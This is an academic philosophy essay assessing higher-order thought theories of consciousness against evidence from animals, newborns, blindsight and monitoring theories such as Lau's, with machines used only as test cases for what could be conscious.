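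However, the chicken may not think anything of the kind. Relief could strengthen the habit of eating the feed, as juice strengthens a monkey's habits, or the leg itself might seem to the chicken to have improved. The evidence would be stronger if the chicken also looked for the feed when its wing hurt, ate some before walking over sharp stones, and ignored it when its leg was visibly injured but numb. A chicken that did all this without separate training would be using one concept in several ways, and none of them seems to require a concept of experience as such. This is the most promising form of the intermediate notion, because we can set the standard without first deciding which animals should meet it. Preferring the medicated feed is not enough to meet that standard.

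The proposal fits older infants better than newborns. Berger and Mylopoulos discuss animals, but say that their arguments arguably extend to infants. Newborns usually have a heel prick in their first few days. If infants learn all their concepts, a newborn has had little time to learn one of pain, and its first pains would presumably come before it had done so. The odd result is the same as before, except that pains would begin to hurt after a few hours or days instead of a few years. Gennaro can avoid it because he thinks some concepts are innate, but then he needs a reason to think the concept of pain is one of them.

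### Learning which sights go with which sounds

Rosenthal (2025), in *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness*, gives a reason why infants and animals would have thoughts about their sensations. An infant has to learn that the sight of its mother's face goes with the sound of her voice, that a surface that looks curved also feels curved, and that certain bodily sensations go with certain things it perceives. He argues roughly as follows.

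1. An infant has to learn which sensations from one sense go with which sensations from another.
2. To register such an association, it must represent the sensations that the association connects.
3. None of the senses can represent an association between two senses, so only a thought can.
4. So the infant has thoughts about its own sensations.

These are higher-order thoughts. Animals also have to coordinate their senses, so they have such thoughts too, and many of their sensations are conscious.

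Rosenthal thinks *thoughts* become conscious in another way, which requires language. Children hear adults describe people as thinking things and learn to do the same. They learn that when they are inclined to say something, they can describe themselves as thinking it. With practice, they become aware of their thoughts without first noticing what they are inclined to say. Behavior other than speech doesn't have the kind of content that could match a thought, so he concludes that animals and infants who can't yet speak probably have no conscious thoughts. He considers this an advantage of the theory, because people are usually confident that animals have conscious perceptions but unsure about their thoughts.

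One objection to the first part is that the associations connect things in the world. The infant can learn that a certain face goes with a certain voice without thinking about its sensations of either. Rosenthal replies that the infant must represent how these things appear to it, since it has access to them only through the sensations they cause.

This doesn't follow. We have access to the stars only through the light that reaches our eyes, but most people who think about stars are not thinking about light. Having to use a sensation to think about a face doesn't mean the thought is about the sensation. If it did, the infant could never have a thought that was only about the world, since it gets all its information about the world through its senses.

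One could test whether an infant's expectations concern its sensations or its mother by letting it hear her voice in a dark room. If the infant has learned that she is where her voice is, it should expect to be able to touch her there. If it has learned only that the sound of her voice goes with a certain visual sensation, it should expect to see her and be surprised when it doesn't. An infant that expected her to be there but did *not* expect to see her in the dark would be distinguishing her presence from its own seeing. That would be some evidence that it has the simple concept of its own sensations that Rosenthal needs, though even this infant might have learned only that faces are invisible in the dark.

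A second objection is that infants could learn the associations statistically, without any thoughts about them. For example, the infant's brain could use the same kind of rule that updates a monkey's expectation of juice. Each time it hears the voice, it could move the strength of the association a tenth of the way towards 1 if the face appears, and a tenth of the way towards 0 if it doesn't. Starting from 0, the strength would reach 0.90 after 22 pairings. The brain would use the signals from both senses, but it wouldn't need any description of them. A computer with a camera and a microphone could follow the same rule.

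Rosenthal accepts that statistical learning plays a significant role, but thinks many associations must also be conceptual. He argues that an infant that hears its mother expects to see her, and surely has a concept of her, so it must register the relevant sights and sounds conceptually too. He may be right that the infant has a concept of its mother, but it can use that concept to think *that's her*, which is a thought about her, without needing another concept for the sound that prompted it.

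Cases where the senses disagree support his argument better. A stick half under water looks bent but feels straight. A creature that learns to trust touch over sight in such cases is doing more than associating two things, because it treats one sense as less reliable than the other. But the device that kept an estimate of its own noise did something similar without having any concepts.

Even if Rosenthal's argument succeeded, it would show only that infants have general thoughts, such as that sights like this go with sounds like that. To make a perception conscious, the infant needs a thought that it is in that state *now*. When it looks at a green wall and hears nothing, the need to match sights with sounds doesn't explain why it would have such a thought.

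Rosenthal cites research by Richard Held and colleagues (2011) as evidence that people have to learn these associations. The researchers tested children who had just gained sight through surgery. The children could distinguish shapes by sight but could not at first match them with shapes they had felt. They were presumably already having visual experiences, so people can have such experiences before learning these associations, at least if they already have concepts of experience. Rosenthal could reply that these children had acquired the concepts they needed by hearing other people talk about seeing. That seems right, but a newborn hasn't had the chance to learn concepts this way.

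### What chimpanzees know about seeing

Experiments might show that animals have concepts of mental states even if none of these arguments does. Rosenthal appeals to evidence that some animals represent others as perceiving things, as do Berger and Mylopoulos. An animal that can think *she sees the banana* presumably has a concept of seeing, which it might also apply to itself.

The best-known evidence comes from Hare, Call and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000). They made a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. Dominants took virtually all the food that they could easily see and reach, but when a barrier hid one piece from the dominant only, the subordinate often got it. According to Hare (2006), subordinates preferred the hidden piece even when they had to choose before seeing the dominant. In a 2001 follow-up, subordinates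 were also more likely to approach hidden food if the dominant hadn't seen where it went.

The original experiments used ten chimpanzees, nine of which served as subordinates, in 27 pairs. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, point out that a subordinate getting more of the hidden food proves little, because the hidden piece is the only one left once the dominant has taken the visible piece and gone. The important measure is which piece the subordinate goes for first. Hare and colleagues had no video recordings of this first choice, and relied on two experimenters agreeing after each trial about which way the subordinate had been heading.

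Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli ran eight experiments with seven chimpanzees and recorded which piece of food the subordinate touched first. As before, subordinates ended up with more of the hidden food, but they did not consistently choose it first. The ones that tended to approach food behind a barrier did so whether or not the barrier blocked the dominant's view, so perhaps they just felt safer eating near a barrier.

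Later results were more favorable. In 2007, Juliane Bräuer and colleagues found that subordinate chimpanzees more often approached the hidden food (reported in Krachun 2009). The same method gave no sign that capuchin monkeys know what others can see. Chimpanzees are probably sensitive to what their rivals can see, at least in some competitive situations.

But they could be sensitive to it without having any concept of a mental state. A chimpanzee could follow the rule "avoid food in a dominant's line of sight", which uses the first-order concept that raised a problem for Gennaro. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli argue that rules like this, about observable behavior, can explain every positive result. Cecilia Heyes proposes explanations based on general processes like memory and attention. For instance, the presence of a competitor might remind an animal of something it had learned earlier.

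Halina argues in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* (2015) that these alternatives lack support of their own. A result is good evidence for a hypothesis only if the test would probably have come out differently had the hypothesis been false. For example, if a scale only detects changes of at least a kilogram, a constant reading is no evidence that a runner lost less than half a kilogram. In Halina's view, these experiments test the hypothesis that animals understand seeing, because chimpanzees might have ignored the barriers, but they don't test the alternatives, whose supporters can explain a negative result just as easily.

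This is a good objection to anyone who invents a new rule after each experiment, but it is less effective against the line-of-sight explanation, which makes definite predictions. Halina's own standard also counts against using the food experiments to support higher-order thought theory. Chimpanzees that tracked only lines of sight and knew nothing of experiences would still prefer the hidden food, so the experiments can't distinguish them from chimpanzees that do know about experiences.

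Some researchers have tried to design a more sensitive test by giving the subject an experience that others' behavior doesn't reveal. Karg and colleagues (2015) describe an experiment in which infants wore blindfolds that were either opaque or secretly see-through. An experimenter then put on a similar blindfold and turned to look at something. Infants who had worn opaque ones followed the experimenter's gaze less often. In their own experiments, Karg and colleagues let chimpanzees learn whether they could see through an object that looked opaque from a distance. The chimpanzees did not use this knowledge to follow a person's gaze, but they did use it when competing with a person for food.

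This result is harder to explain by a rule about where eyes point, because the two screens looked alike. But a chimpanzee could learn that one screen blocks lines of sight and the other doesn't as a fact about the screens, much as it could learn that one fence has a hole in it. The result therefore makes it more plausible that chimpanzees have a concept of seeing as a mental state, but it can be explained without one.

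### Monkeys that decline memory tests

Experiments on metacognition come closer to what the theory needs because they concern an animal's own states. In 2001, Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, asked them to pick it out from several others. On some trials they could decline the test and take a less preferred food. They had to decide before they saw the options, so they couldn't base their decision on how hard the test looked.

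Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60% of trials and otherwise guesses among four options. If it has to take every test, it gets 60% + (40% × 25%) = 70% of them right. If it declines tests at random, it still gets 70% of the ones it takes right. If it can recognize half of the times it has forgotten, and declines only those tests, it takes 80% of the tests and gets 65/80, or about 81%, of them right. So a monkey that does better on tests it chooses to take than on tests it has to take must be responding to something that is correlated with remembering.

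Paul and colleagues report that Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they couldn't avoid. The monkeys also declined more often after long delays, according to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*. Hampton had only two monkeys, one of which met his criteria in every condition and the other in all but one. But later experiments had similar results. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, monkeys also tend to decline when experimenters haven't shown them a picture to remember. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018), monkeys saw five images in a row and had to say which of two had come first. They more often avoided tests on images that had appeared close together, which they also tended to get wrong.

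The first-order explanation is that the monkey works like the device that declined when its reading was near zero. It takes the test if a memory signal is above a threshold, without representing its memory *as* a memory. Carruthers defends explanations of this general kind. Gennaro replies that crediting animals with metacognition can be simpler than giving an elaborate first-order account of each experiment. But a rule with one comparison isn't elaborate, and it is hard to see why it would be more complicated than a thought.

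The memory tests are still better evidence than some other experiments. Gennaro describes a dolphin that learned to press one paddle if a sound matched a sample and another if it didn't. It could also press an "escape" paddle for a middling reward, and it did so in much the same way as humans and monkeys do when unsure. But the difficult sounds were all close to the sample, so the dolphin could have learned to escape from sounds in that range. In the memory tests, no sound or picture in the monkey's surroundings corresponds to having forgotten.

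Hampton (2019) thinks some of this metacognition is based on introspecting private states. The best reason to agree is that monkeys use what they detect in several ways. They decline tests, look for information they lack, and bet on their answers. In one betting experiment, rhesus monkeys tried to identify a picture they had seen, then touched an icon for high or low confidence. They chose high confidence more often after right answers than after wrong ones. If a monkey can use the same internal signal in new tasks without relearning it each time, it shows at least one sign of having a concept.

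The results also raise a problem for Rosenthal's view that animals' thoughts are probably not conscious. He argues that thoughts about one's own *thoughts* require language, but he also cites metacognition in apes and monkeys as strong evidence that they can have higher-order thoughts. Being unsure whether an answer is right seems to be about a judgment, not a sensation. If metacognition involves higher-order thoughts, some of them seem to be about judgments, so monkeys' judgments may be conscious. If it doesn't, it isn't direct evidence that monkeys have higher-order thoughts about anything. Rosenthal could reply that the monkeys assess remembered images, which are sensory, but that fits memory for pictures better than memory for the order of events.

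Berger and Mylopoulos avoid this problem because they neither rule out conscious thoughts in animals nor rely on metacognition as evidence. But this caution leaves them without the most direct experimental support for their view.

### Blindsight in monkeys

Rosenthal proposes that tests on animals start with cases where we have reason to think that an animal's perception is unconscious, rather than with a search for higher-order thoughts. In the 1960s, researchers at Cambridge removed the primary visual cortex of a monkey called Helen. She eventually learned to avoid obstacles, pick up tiny objects and catch flies in midair. Because similar damage in humans removes conscious vision, Rosenthal concludes that Helen did all this without seeing consciously. If so, even fluent behavior doesn't show that a perception is conscious. The only known human patient with complete blindsight can also avoid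 obstacles, but not fluently or comfortably.

Rosenthal notes that Helen's vision may never have been conscious, and that her recovery may have simply restored what she had before. He thinks an experiment that Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig published in 1995 makes this very unlikely.

Researchers tested three macaques that had lost the primary visual cortex on the left side, which affects vision on the right. When a light appeared, the monkeys had to touch its position on a screen. On some trials they could also touch a "blank" area, which they had learned to use when there was no light. For lights on the affected side, they touched the blank area whenever they could. When that option wasn't available, they often touched the correct position. They never touched the blank area for lights on the normal side. Human patients behave similarly when they deny seeing anything but guess correctly under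 pressure.

Dennett worried that an animal trained to press a button for "I see it" might only have a conditioned response to an unconscious perception. So Rosenthal proposes an indirect test, which checks for unconscious perception. The monkeys' vision on the affected side passes the test, because they treat a light there as absent but can still locate it. Their vision on the normal side doesn't pass, so he infers that it is conscious.

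This inference works only if all unconscious vision would pass the test, but strong unconscious vision might not. The cautious patient in the earlier model denied seeing most of the faint lights but could usually choose correctly between two options. If lights on the normal side produced an average signal of 5 instead of 1.5, the patient would report about 98% of them with the same threshold of 3. A simple machine could produce this pattern without being conscious of the lights on either side. Dennett's worry also applies here, because touching the position of a light on the normal side could be a conditioned response to a strong unconscious signal.

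Rosenthal makes much the same objection to Birch, who has proposed that conscious perception makes possible some behavior that unconscious perception does not. Conscious perceptions usually have stronger signals too, Rosenthal replies, and this may explain the difference. An experimenter could control for this by dimming the lights on the normal side until the monkeys located them no better than those on the affected side. If the monkeys still reported the lights on the normal side and denied those on the affected side, signal strength alone would not explain the difference in their reports.

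A different experiment is harder to explain by signal strength. Bownds (2021), in *Evidence that monkeys have conscious awareness of self*, quotes research by Moshe Shay Ben-Haim and colleagues, who used a task in which seen and unseen cues have opposite effects on people. A cue on one side of the screen means that a target will appear on the other. People who see the cue learn to look to the other side, but a cue too brief to see draws their attention to its own side and slows them down. Rhesus monkeys showed the same reversal. A weaker signal would normally produce a smaller effect, not an opposite one, although a strong signal might trigger a second unconscious process that a weak one doesn't. The result concerns awareness of a cue, so the title's "awareness of self" is an exaggeration.

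Rosenthal suggests that experiments on change blindness could extend the method to other species. People often fail to notice a large change in a scene even though they register it unconsciously. Chimpanzees and pigeons miss such changes too. If a pigeon indicated that nothing had changed, but its behavior showed that it had registered the change, we could compare this with cases where it indicated a change.

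If all these experiments succeed, then together with what we know about humans, they would be good evidence that monkeys, and perhaps pigeons, have both conscious and unconscious vision. But they would not show that higher-order thoughts make the difference between the two. In the blindsight experiment, the monkeys report whether there is a *light*, not whether they see one. A first-order theorist can say that perceptions on the normal side are conscious because they are available for judgments about the world, while those on the affected side are not available in this way and so are not conscious.

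Taken alone, a successful test would help the critic. For the necessity half of the dilemma, the critic needs a creature that has experiences but lacks the relevant thoughts, and the test would make it more certain that monkeys have experiences. To support the theory, a defender would also need separate evidence that monkeys have concepts of their sensations, such as the flexible use of a painkiller imagined for the chicken. The theory would be best supported if species that passed one kind of test always passed the other, especially if the species were otherwise about equally intelligent. A species that showed the signs of conscious vision but could never use a concept of a sensation in a new way would be evidence against the theory. Newborns are too young to take either kind of test.

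## Adding a condition on what the detection does

Nobody has shown that newborns have even simple concepts of their sensations. A defender of the theory could therefore stop requiring concepts, let the higher-order state be as simple as a monitoring signal, and add a condition on what the signal does or how it connects to the state it is about. Many theorists who propose such conditions would not call the result a thought. But the name matters less than whether the condition includes the newborn, excludes the computer and the unnoticed error, and has a justification besides getting these cases right.

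### Scanning one's own perceptions

Inner-sense theory, which Armstrong and Lycan defended, treats awareness of one's mental states as a kind of perception. The eyes and ears supply detailed representations of the world. According to the theory, the brain also has scanners that produce equally detailed representations of those representations. When someone consciously sees a tomato, one state represents red and another represents an experience of red. In blindsight, the scanner doesn't detect the first state, which can still guide the patient's guesses but doesn't feel like anything.

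The scanner doesn't need concepts, so a newborn could have one. But Carruthers objected that it would have to be almost as complex as the visual system, because it would have to detect brain events and work out from them, in full detail, what the person is experiencing. Such a complex system would need to have some advantage that explains why it evolved. The most plausible suggestion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it helps creatures understand and manipulate one another. If so, a newborn would have little use for it yet. Brown and colleagues say the theory has also lost support because nobody has found an inner sense in the brain.

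The requirement of detail would exclude the typist's error signal, which registers a mismatch but doesn't reproduce the command to move, and a computer that reads a single number from a register. But it wouldn't exclude a phone that copies a photograph pixel by pixel to check it for blur. It is also unclear why detail should matter, since a dull ache is painful even though it has very little detail.

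Lycan abandoned the theory in a 2014 article with Sauret, having decided that attention could make a state conscious without representing it. Attention may strengthen a perception much as turning up a radio makes a broadcast easier to hear without describing it.

This accounts for the typist fairly well, because the typist is presumably attending to the text and not to the commands that move each finger. But Lycan's extra condition now provides the whole explanation, and the higher-order state plays no part in it. In *Conceptualizing Consciousness*, Berger and Brown classify a similar theory by Jesse Prinz as first-order.

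### Sorting signals from noise

Lau, in *The Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, describes his view as a version of inner-sense theory, but his monitor has the more specific job of deciding which perceptual signals to trust. Michel explains in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* that brain cells that usually respond to faces can fire just as strongly when there is no face. Remembering or expecting something can also activate the visual areas. A creature that believed all of these signals would constantly be wrong about its surroundings.

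The monitor could use several cues, such as how far the activity exceeds its usual level and whether it changes at will. *Perceptual reality monitoring as higher-order inference on sensory precision* models the decision as evaluating how precise the sensory signal is. The improved device described earlier similarly estimated its own noise before deciding whether to answer.

Lau's monitor produces something like a pointer in programming, which gives the address where data are stored without repeating the data. If a representation of a red dot is at address 101, the monitor's output means roughly that what is at 101 reflects the world right now. The system that forms beliefs can then look up what is at 101. The result is an inclination to believe that there is a red dot, which persists even in someone who knows there isn't one. On this theory, a perception is conscious when the monitor sends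 the belief system a pointer to it. The theory largely avoids Carruthers's objection about complexity, since a pointer can be very simple.

Michel uses the theory to explain blindsight. Suppose that activity in part of the visual cortex averages 100 units when nothing is there and 150 when a light appears, and that the monitor accepts anything above 125. Brain damage then halves both figures, to 50 and 75. The light still raises activity by half, which may be enough to guide a guess. But the monitor's threshold hasn't adjusted to the lower level of noise, so the monitor rejects the signal and the patient reports seeing nothing.

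Michel also cites experiments in which the visual cortex happened to be more excitable just before a stimulus appeared. People then rated stimuli as more visible, even when they were no more accurate. Perhaps the monitor failed to adjust for the unusual background activity.

Neither finding is strong evidence for a monitor, because a simpler theory could explain both: people see whatever produces enough activity. A better test would change the monitor's estimate of the noise while leaving the visual activity alone. For example, if a patient's monitor gradually adjusted to the new noise level, the patient should start to see lights again without any change in the visual cortex.

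Strong stimuli that disappear from view give Lau better support. An image that a special contact lens holds still on the retina usually fades. A bright yellow disc can vanish when a grid of blue crosses rotates behind it. Michel suggests that the monitor rejects the fixed image because things in the world don't usually follow eye movements, and rejects the disc because it behaves like a blind spot in the eye. Simple adaptation to an unchanging stimulus may also contribute, though Michel argues that it can't explain all the results with fixed images.

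Lau's condition is better motivated than the requirement of detail, because a creature with noisy senses needs to sort signals from noise whether or not doing so makes anything conscious. It also does fairly well on the test cases. A newborn's neurons are noisy, so it would benefit from a monitor, and on a modest view of belief it may have beliefs that the monitor could inform. The typist's error signal concerns a command and doesn't affect what the typist believes. A computer that only reads a register isn't sorting signals from noise.

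However, the device that estimated its own noise did sort them, and it seemed no more likely to feel anything. It lacks a system for forming beliefs. Michel describes a robot that has such a system, along with color sensors and a monitor. The robot might report that it knows nothing red is there but still has an urge to believe that something is. Michel thinks this is as good a guess as any about what a conscious machine would be like.

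Perhaps it is, but if beliefs make the difference between the device and the robot, a first-order theorist like Tye can agree. He already holds that perceptions with the right content are conscious when they are available for forming beliefs. Lau therefore has to show that the monitor contributes something more.

Daydreams complicate this condition because someone who vividly imagines a friend's face has a conscious experience, yet a reliable monitor should label the image as internally generated. If that label keeps the image from reaching the belief system, the theory wrongly implies that the daydream is unconscious. If the monitor instead sends the belief system a pointer to the image with the label attached, the image is conscious because the pointer arrives, whether or not the monitor classified it as real.

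Weisberg and Rosenthal have the opposite worry. They doubt that a pointer represents a perception fully enough to make anyone aware of having it. They also note that Lau doesn't endorse the transitivity principle, so he may not consider this a problem.

### Giving one state two contents

Carruthers's former theory, which needs no scanner and no actual higher-order thought, relies on the idea that what a state represents depends partly on what other systems can do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a device that turns a camera's picture into a pattern of touches on a blind person's back or tongue. At first, users feel only tickling. Once they have practiced controlling the camera, they start to perceive objects in space, such as a ball coming towards them. The touches are the same as before, but the systems that plan and control movement have learned to use them differently.

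In Carruthers's view, a perception of green gains its second content, *seeming green*, in a similar way, because a "mindreading" system that attributes mental states to oneself and others can treat the perception as an experience. The content *seeming green* depends on the content *green*, so the two can't conflict. An inner scanner, by contrast, might malfunction and make a person judge that a tomato is red but seems orange.

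One reply to Rosenthal's complaint about unused dispositions uses an example from Dennett. People can know that wild zebras don't wear overcoats without ever having considered it, because they would agree if asked. This shows that some knowledge is dispositional, but it does little to support a dispositional account of experience, because knowing about the zebras doesn't feel like anything until the question comes up.

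Carruthers's condition excludes the computer, which has no mindreading system, and the typist's command, which isn't available to one. But it also excludes the newborn. Once a mindreading system is in place, the second content requires nothing more, but the system itself requires concepts of experience. The theory therefore faces the same problem with newborns as the demanding notion of thought.

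Robert Van Gulick tries to avoid this by leaving the higher-order representation implicit in how an experience affects other mental states and behavior. A newborn wouldn't need a concept of pain if its reaction to the pain already represented the pain implicitly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this makes implicit representation far too common. A creature's drinking implicitly represents that it is thirsty. By the same standard, the typist's slowing down after a mistake implicitly represents the faulty command, and a program that acts on the value in a register implicitly represents the register.

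In Van Gulick's more demanding version, a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely and builds it into a model of the self in its surroundings. This excludes a simple computer and seems to exclude the typist's command, and it might include a newborn with a rudimentary sense of its own body. But it might also include a robot vacuum cleaner, which can keep a map of a room with itself on it and share its sensor readings with the rest of its software. Van Gulick could require a richer model of the self, but not one so rich that it excludes the newborn.

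### Joining the two states together

On a self-representational theory, a conscious state represents itself as well as the world. In Uriah Kriegel's and Gennaro's versions, it is a single complex state made up of a perception and an awareness of that perception. Kriegel adds that a real psychological process must integrate the parts, so that the whole has effects that the parts would not have if they merely occurred together.

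Neither Kriegel nor Van Gulick fully explains why integration should produce experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests an explanation based on the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit. Someone may at first see only curved lines. When they recognize a rabbit, the concept combines with the perception, and the figure looks as if it has a front and a back. Perhaps the concept of experience can combine with a perception in the same way, so that the perception presents itself as an experience.

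The drawing shows that a concept can change what an experience is like. But the viewer was already conscious of the lines before recognizing the rabbit, so the example gives no reason to think that adding a concept could turn an unconscious perception into a conscious one.

Weisberg and Rosenthal ask what the "glue" between the two parts is supposed to be. They argue that without any glue, the theory is just higher-order thought theory in different words, and that if there is some, it needs to be described because it may be what explains consciousness.

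Vincent Picciuto also objects that a perception of green could be integrated with the judgment "I am experiencing yellow". He proposes that the higher-order part *quotes* the perception instead of describing it, which removes the mismatch, roughly as quotation marks can pick out a word without saying what it means. But the newborn probably can't quote a state if doing so requires the concept of experience. If it requires only a label, a computer can quote any value in its memory by attaching one.

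Integration is also easy to achieve, unless the word has a special meaning here. A message sent over a network often includes a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message. The receiving computer accepts the message only if the two parts match. So the complete message has an effect that neither part would have alone, and one part carries information about the other.

### Whether the higher-order part still matters

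The verdicts below are inferences from how each proposal works, since its supporters mostly haven't discussed these particular cases.

| Added condition | Includes the newborn? | Excludes the computer reading its registers? | Excludes the unnoticed error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detailed inner scan | Possibly | Yes, but not every computer | Yes |
| Implicit self-representation | Yes | No | No |
| Availability to mindreading | No | Yes | Yes |
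| A monitor that informs beliefs | Probably | Yes, but not some robots | Yes |
| Integration with the perception | Only if it needs no concept of experience | Only if it needs more than a label or checksum | Probably |

Lau's proposal does best. It is also the only one whose condition has an obvious purpose in a creature that can't think about minds.

Fitting the cases isn't enough if the higher-order part of the theory contributes nothing. But that part can be necessary even when another condition explains the difference between the cases. A fire needs both heat and oxygen, even if every room contains oxygen and only heat explains why one room is on fire and another isn't. A defender can likewise say that experience needs both self-monitoring and an effect on beliefs.

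To support this, the defender needs two cases that differ in self-monitoring but are otherwise alike. An experiment that Lau and Richard Passingham published in 2006 comes close. They found conditions in which people were equally good at identifying a stimulus but differed in how often they reported seeing it. Part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was more active when reports were more frequent. So whether people say they see a stimulus depends partly on something besides their ability to identify it. That could be a monitor, or it could be whatever makes a perception available for beliefs and reports. The experiment doesn't show which, and a first-order theorist needs only the second to explain the result.

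### The problem of the rock

The necessity half of the dilemma did not challenge the claim that a thought in the demanding sense would be *enough* for experience. Alvin Goldman's problem of the rock gives a reason to doubt that claim. Thinking about a rock does not make the rock conscious, and it is not obvious why thinking about a pain should make the pain conscious.

Lycan replied that a rock isn't a mental state, so it isn't the kind of thing that could be conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal say that a higher-order thought attributes a state to oneself, and it is unclear what it would mean to attribute a rock state to oneself. Van Gulick and Gennaro point out that a rock can't become part of a complex mental state. These replies explain well why the rock stays unconscious, but they don't explain how a thought about a pain makes the pain conscious.

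Perhaps the detection doesn't have to do anything *to* the pain. When a man dies, his wife becomes a widow without anything inside her having to change. His house doesn't become a widow, because only people can be widows. According to *phenomenally hot*, a blog post about a seminar that Block taught, Rosenthal makes a similar comparison with a baseball umpire, who makes a runner out by calling him out but isn't out himself.

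The rock is no problem if being conscious is like being a widow. But a woman is a widow simply because her husband has died, whereas hurting seems to be more than having a thought about one's pain. The umpire's call has its power only because the rules of baseball grant it, and defenders of the theory have to explain what gives a higher-order thought the power to make a mental state conscious.

Rosenthal offers some evidence that higher-order thoughts can affect experience. People who take a course in wine tasting learn new concepts, such as "oaky", and wine then tastes different to them. If new concepts can change what an experience is like, perhaps higher-order thoughts are the reason it is like anything at all. However, "oaky" is a concept of a quality of the wine, not of the drinker's experience, so the new taste could result from better first-order perception.

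Berger and Brown hold that a person has an experience because they have a higher-order thought, not because the thought transfers consciousness to its target. In their view, thinking about a pain gives the pain no new properties, just as thinking about a table gives the table none. This answers the objection that thinking about a rock should make the rock conscious, but it also means that the thought must be enough for the experience even when the pain doesn't exist.

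### A thought with no target

Block argued in 2011 that this possibility is fatal to any higher-order theory that claims to explain experience. *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness* (Farrell, 2017) sets out the argument step by step. Applied to pain, it goes roughly as follows.

1. Someone has a suitable thought that they are in pain, so their pain is conscious, but they are not in pain.
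2. If their pain is conscious, there is something it is like for them to be in pain.
3. If there is something it is like for them to be in pain, a feeling of pain is occurring.
4. If a feeling of pain is occurring, they are in pain.
5. So they are in pain and not in pain.

A defender can reject step 1 by requiring the pain to exist. Gennaro does this because he thinks a conscious state needs both a thought and its target. Marchesi (2021), in *A heterodox defense of the actualist higher-order thought theory*, also defends a version in which both states exist, and says it is disputable whether false thoughts are a problem for it.

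This does protect the biconditional, because if there is no pain, there is no state that the thought has failed to make conscious. But the defender still has to say what the person feels. If they feel exactly what someone in pain feels, then experience can occur without a conscious state, and a theory of conscious states doesn't fully explain experience. If they feel nothing, then the thought isn't enough for experience.

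Weisberg and Rosenthal choose the first option and reject step 4. They hold that a conscious state need not exist. Macbeth is in some sense aware of a dagger although there is no dagger, and a person can be aware of a nonexistent pain in the same sense. Block had accused Weisberg of "abusing the notion of what-it-is-like-ness" by saying this. Weisberg (2011) admits it, but replies that his notion is the one that matters for a theory of consciousness.

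Farrell thinks this changes the subject. He argues that the feeling of a migraine, as usually understood, occurs only in someone who has a migraine. Higher-order theorists use the same words for representing oneself as having a migraine, which can happen without one. He may be right about how the words are usually used, but a defender could accept this and still insist that someone who falsely thinks they have a migraine is suffering.

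The blog post suggests another solution, which Brown has since developed into a theory. On this view, the thought itself is the state there is something it is like to be in, so an experience always involves a real state. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that there would then be nothing it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain.

So the theory can avoid the contradiction, though with some drawbacks. Block's other complaint is harder to answer. Pain is unpleasant and agitating, and it makes people want it to stop. There is no reason to expect a *thought* about pain to have these effects, just as thinking that one is rich doesn't provide any money. Rosenthal again replies that for pain, unlike wealth, seeming to have it is enough. But the seeming consists of a thought that the person doesn't know they are having. It is hard to see why that thought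 should hurt when, on the same theory, an unconscious pain doesn't.

Rosenthal cites some dental patients who report pain from the drill even though the nerves in the tooth are dead. After the dentist stops and explains this, they experience only noise and vibration when the drilling resumes. Rosenthal thinks that fear, together with the noise and vibration, made them believe they were in pain when they weren't. But dead nerves in the tooth don't rule out a pain state in the brain. The fear could have caused a real first-order pain, the reverse of a placebo effect, or the patients could have vividly imagined one.

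Weisberg and Rosenthal also cite change blindness, in which people can seem to keep seeing an object as it was before it changed. This is better evidence that people can be wrong about what they are seeing, but the visual system might retain the old version while registering the new one. And these people are still seeing something, so the experiments don't show what a thought would be like with no perception behind it.

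No experiment has isolated such a thought, so the dispute rests largely on whether one finds it credible that a thought alone could hurt. Block's doubt seems reasonable, at least for pain. If he is right, the theory has a more serious problem than the original dilemma suggested. An intermediate notion of thought could still have worked under that dilemma, because every case that met the demanding standard could still be a case of experience. But the person imagined earlier, who thinks "I am in pain" and feels nothing, meets the demanding standard without experiencing pain. Any looser standard would include this person too, so no standard between the thin and demanding notions could make the biconditional true as a theory of experience. The defender would have to require a real target as well as a thought, and explain what the target contributes.

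## Whether one standard can cover humans, other animals and machines

Higher-order thought theory makes a claim about every mental state of every subject, and both halves of the dilemma rely on this. But perhaps no single condition makes mental states conscious in every kind of being. If so, a wrong answer about computers would not count against a theory about people.

### The dilemma of demandingness

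Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, raises a problem for using theories developed for humans to find out which animals are conscious. His main example is global workspace theory, which holds, like Carruthers's later view, that a perception is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems, including those for speech. Researchers test the theory by comparing people's brain activity when they report seeing a stimulus and when they don't. So the evidence supports, at most, the claim that the full human network is enough for consciousness.

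No other animal has the full human network, because none has human language. On a cautious interpretation, the theory therefore implies nothing about other animals. On a more ambitious one, any global workspace makes its contents conscious, but then we have to decide which parts of the human network are dispensable. If any broadcast network is enough, very simple robots are conscious. Birch sees no principled way to choose, because we would first need to know which animals and which people with brain damage are conscious, and we were relying on the theory to find that out.

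One could instead start with a condition that many animals meet. Björn Merker proposed that the midbrain, an evolutionarily ancient part of the brain, is enough for consciousness without the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein then argued that insects are conscious because part of their brain does a similar job. Merker relied heavily on children born with severe damage to the cortex who, according to their carers, recognized people and responded to them with apparent emotion. But these children have varying amounts of cortex left, and they cannot report whether they experience anything. People with blindsight deny seeing things in part of their visual field even though their midbrain is intact.

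A strong condition has good support but applies to few animals, if any, and weakening it to cover many animals leaves it poorly supported. This dilemma is about evidence, since global workspace theory could be true of bees even if nobody could show that it is. Critics use the dilemma about thought, by contrast, to argue that higher-order thought theory is false however its defenders interpret "thought".

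The two dilemmas are also in tension. The critic of higher-order thought theory needs to know that a newborn's pain is conscious, but newborns can't report their experiences any more than Merker's patients could. Newborns are a better case because their brains are immature rather than damaged. Still, a critic who dismisses all evidence from subjects who can't report would lose the best premise in the necessity half.

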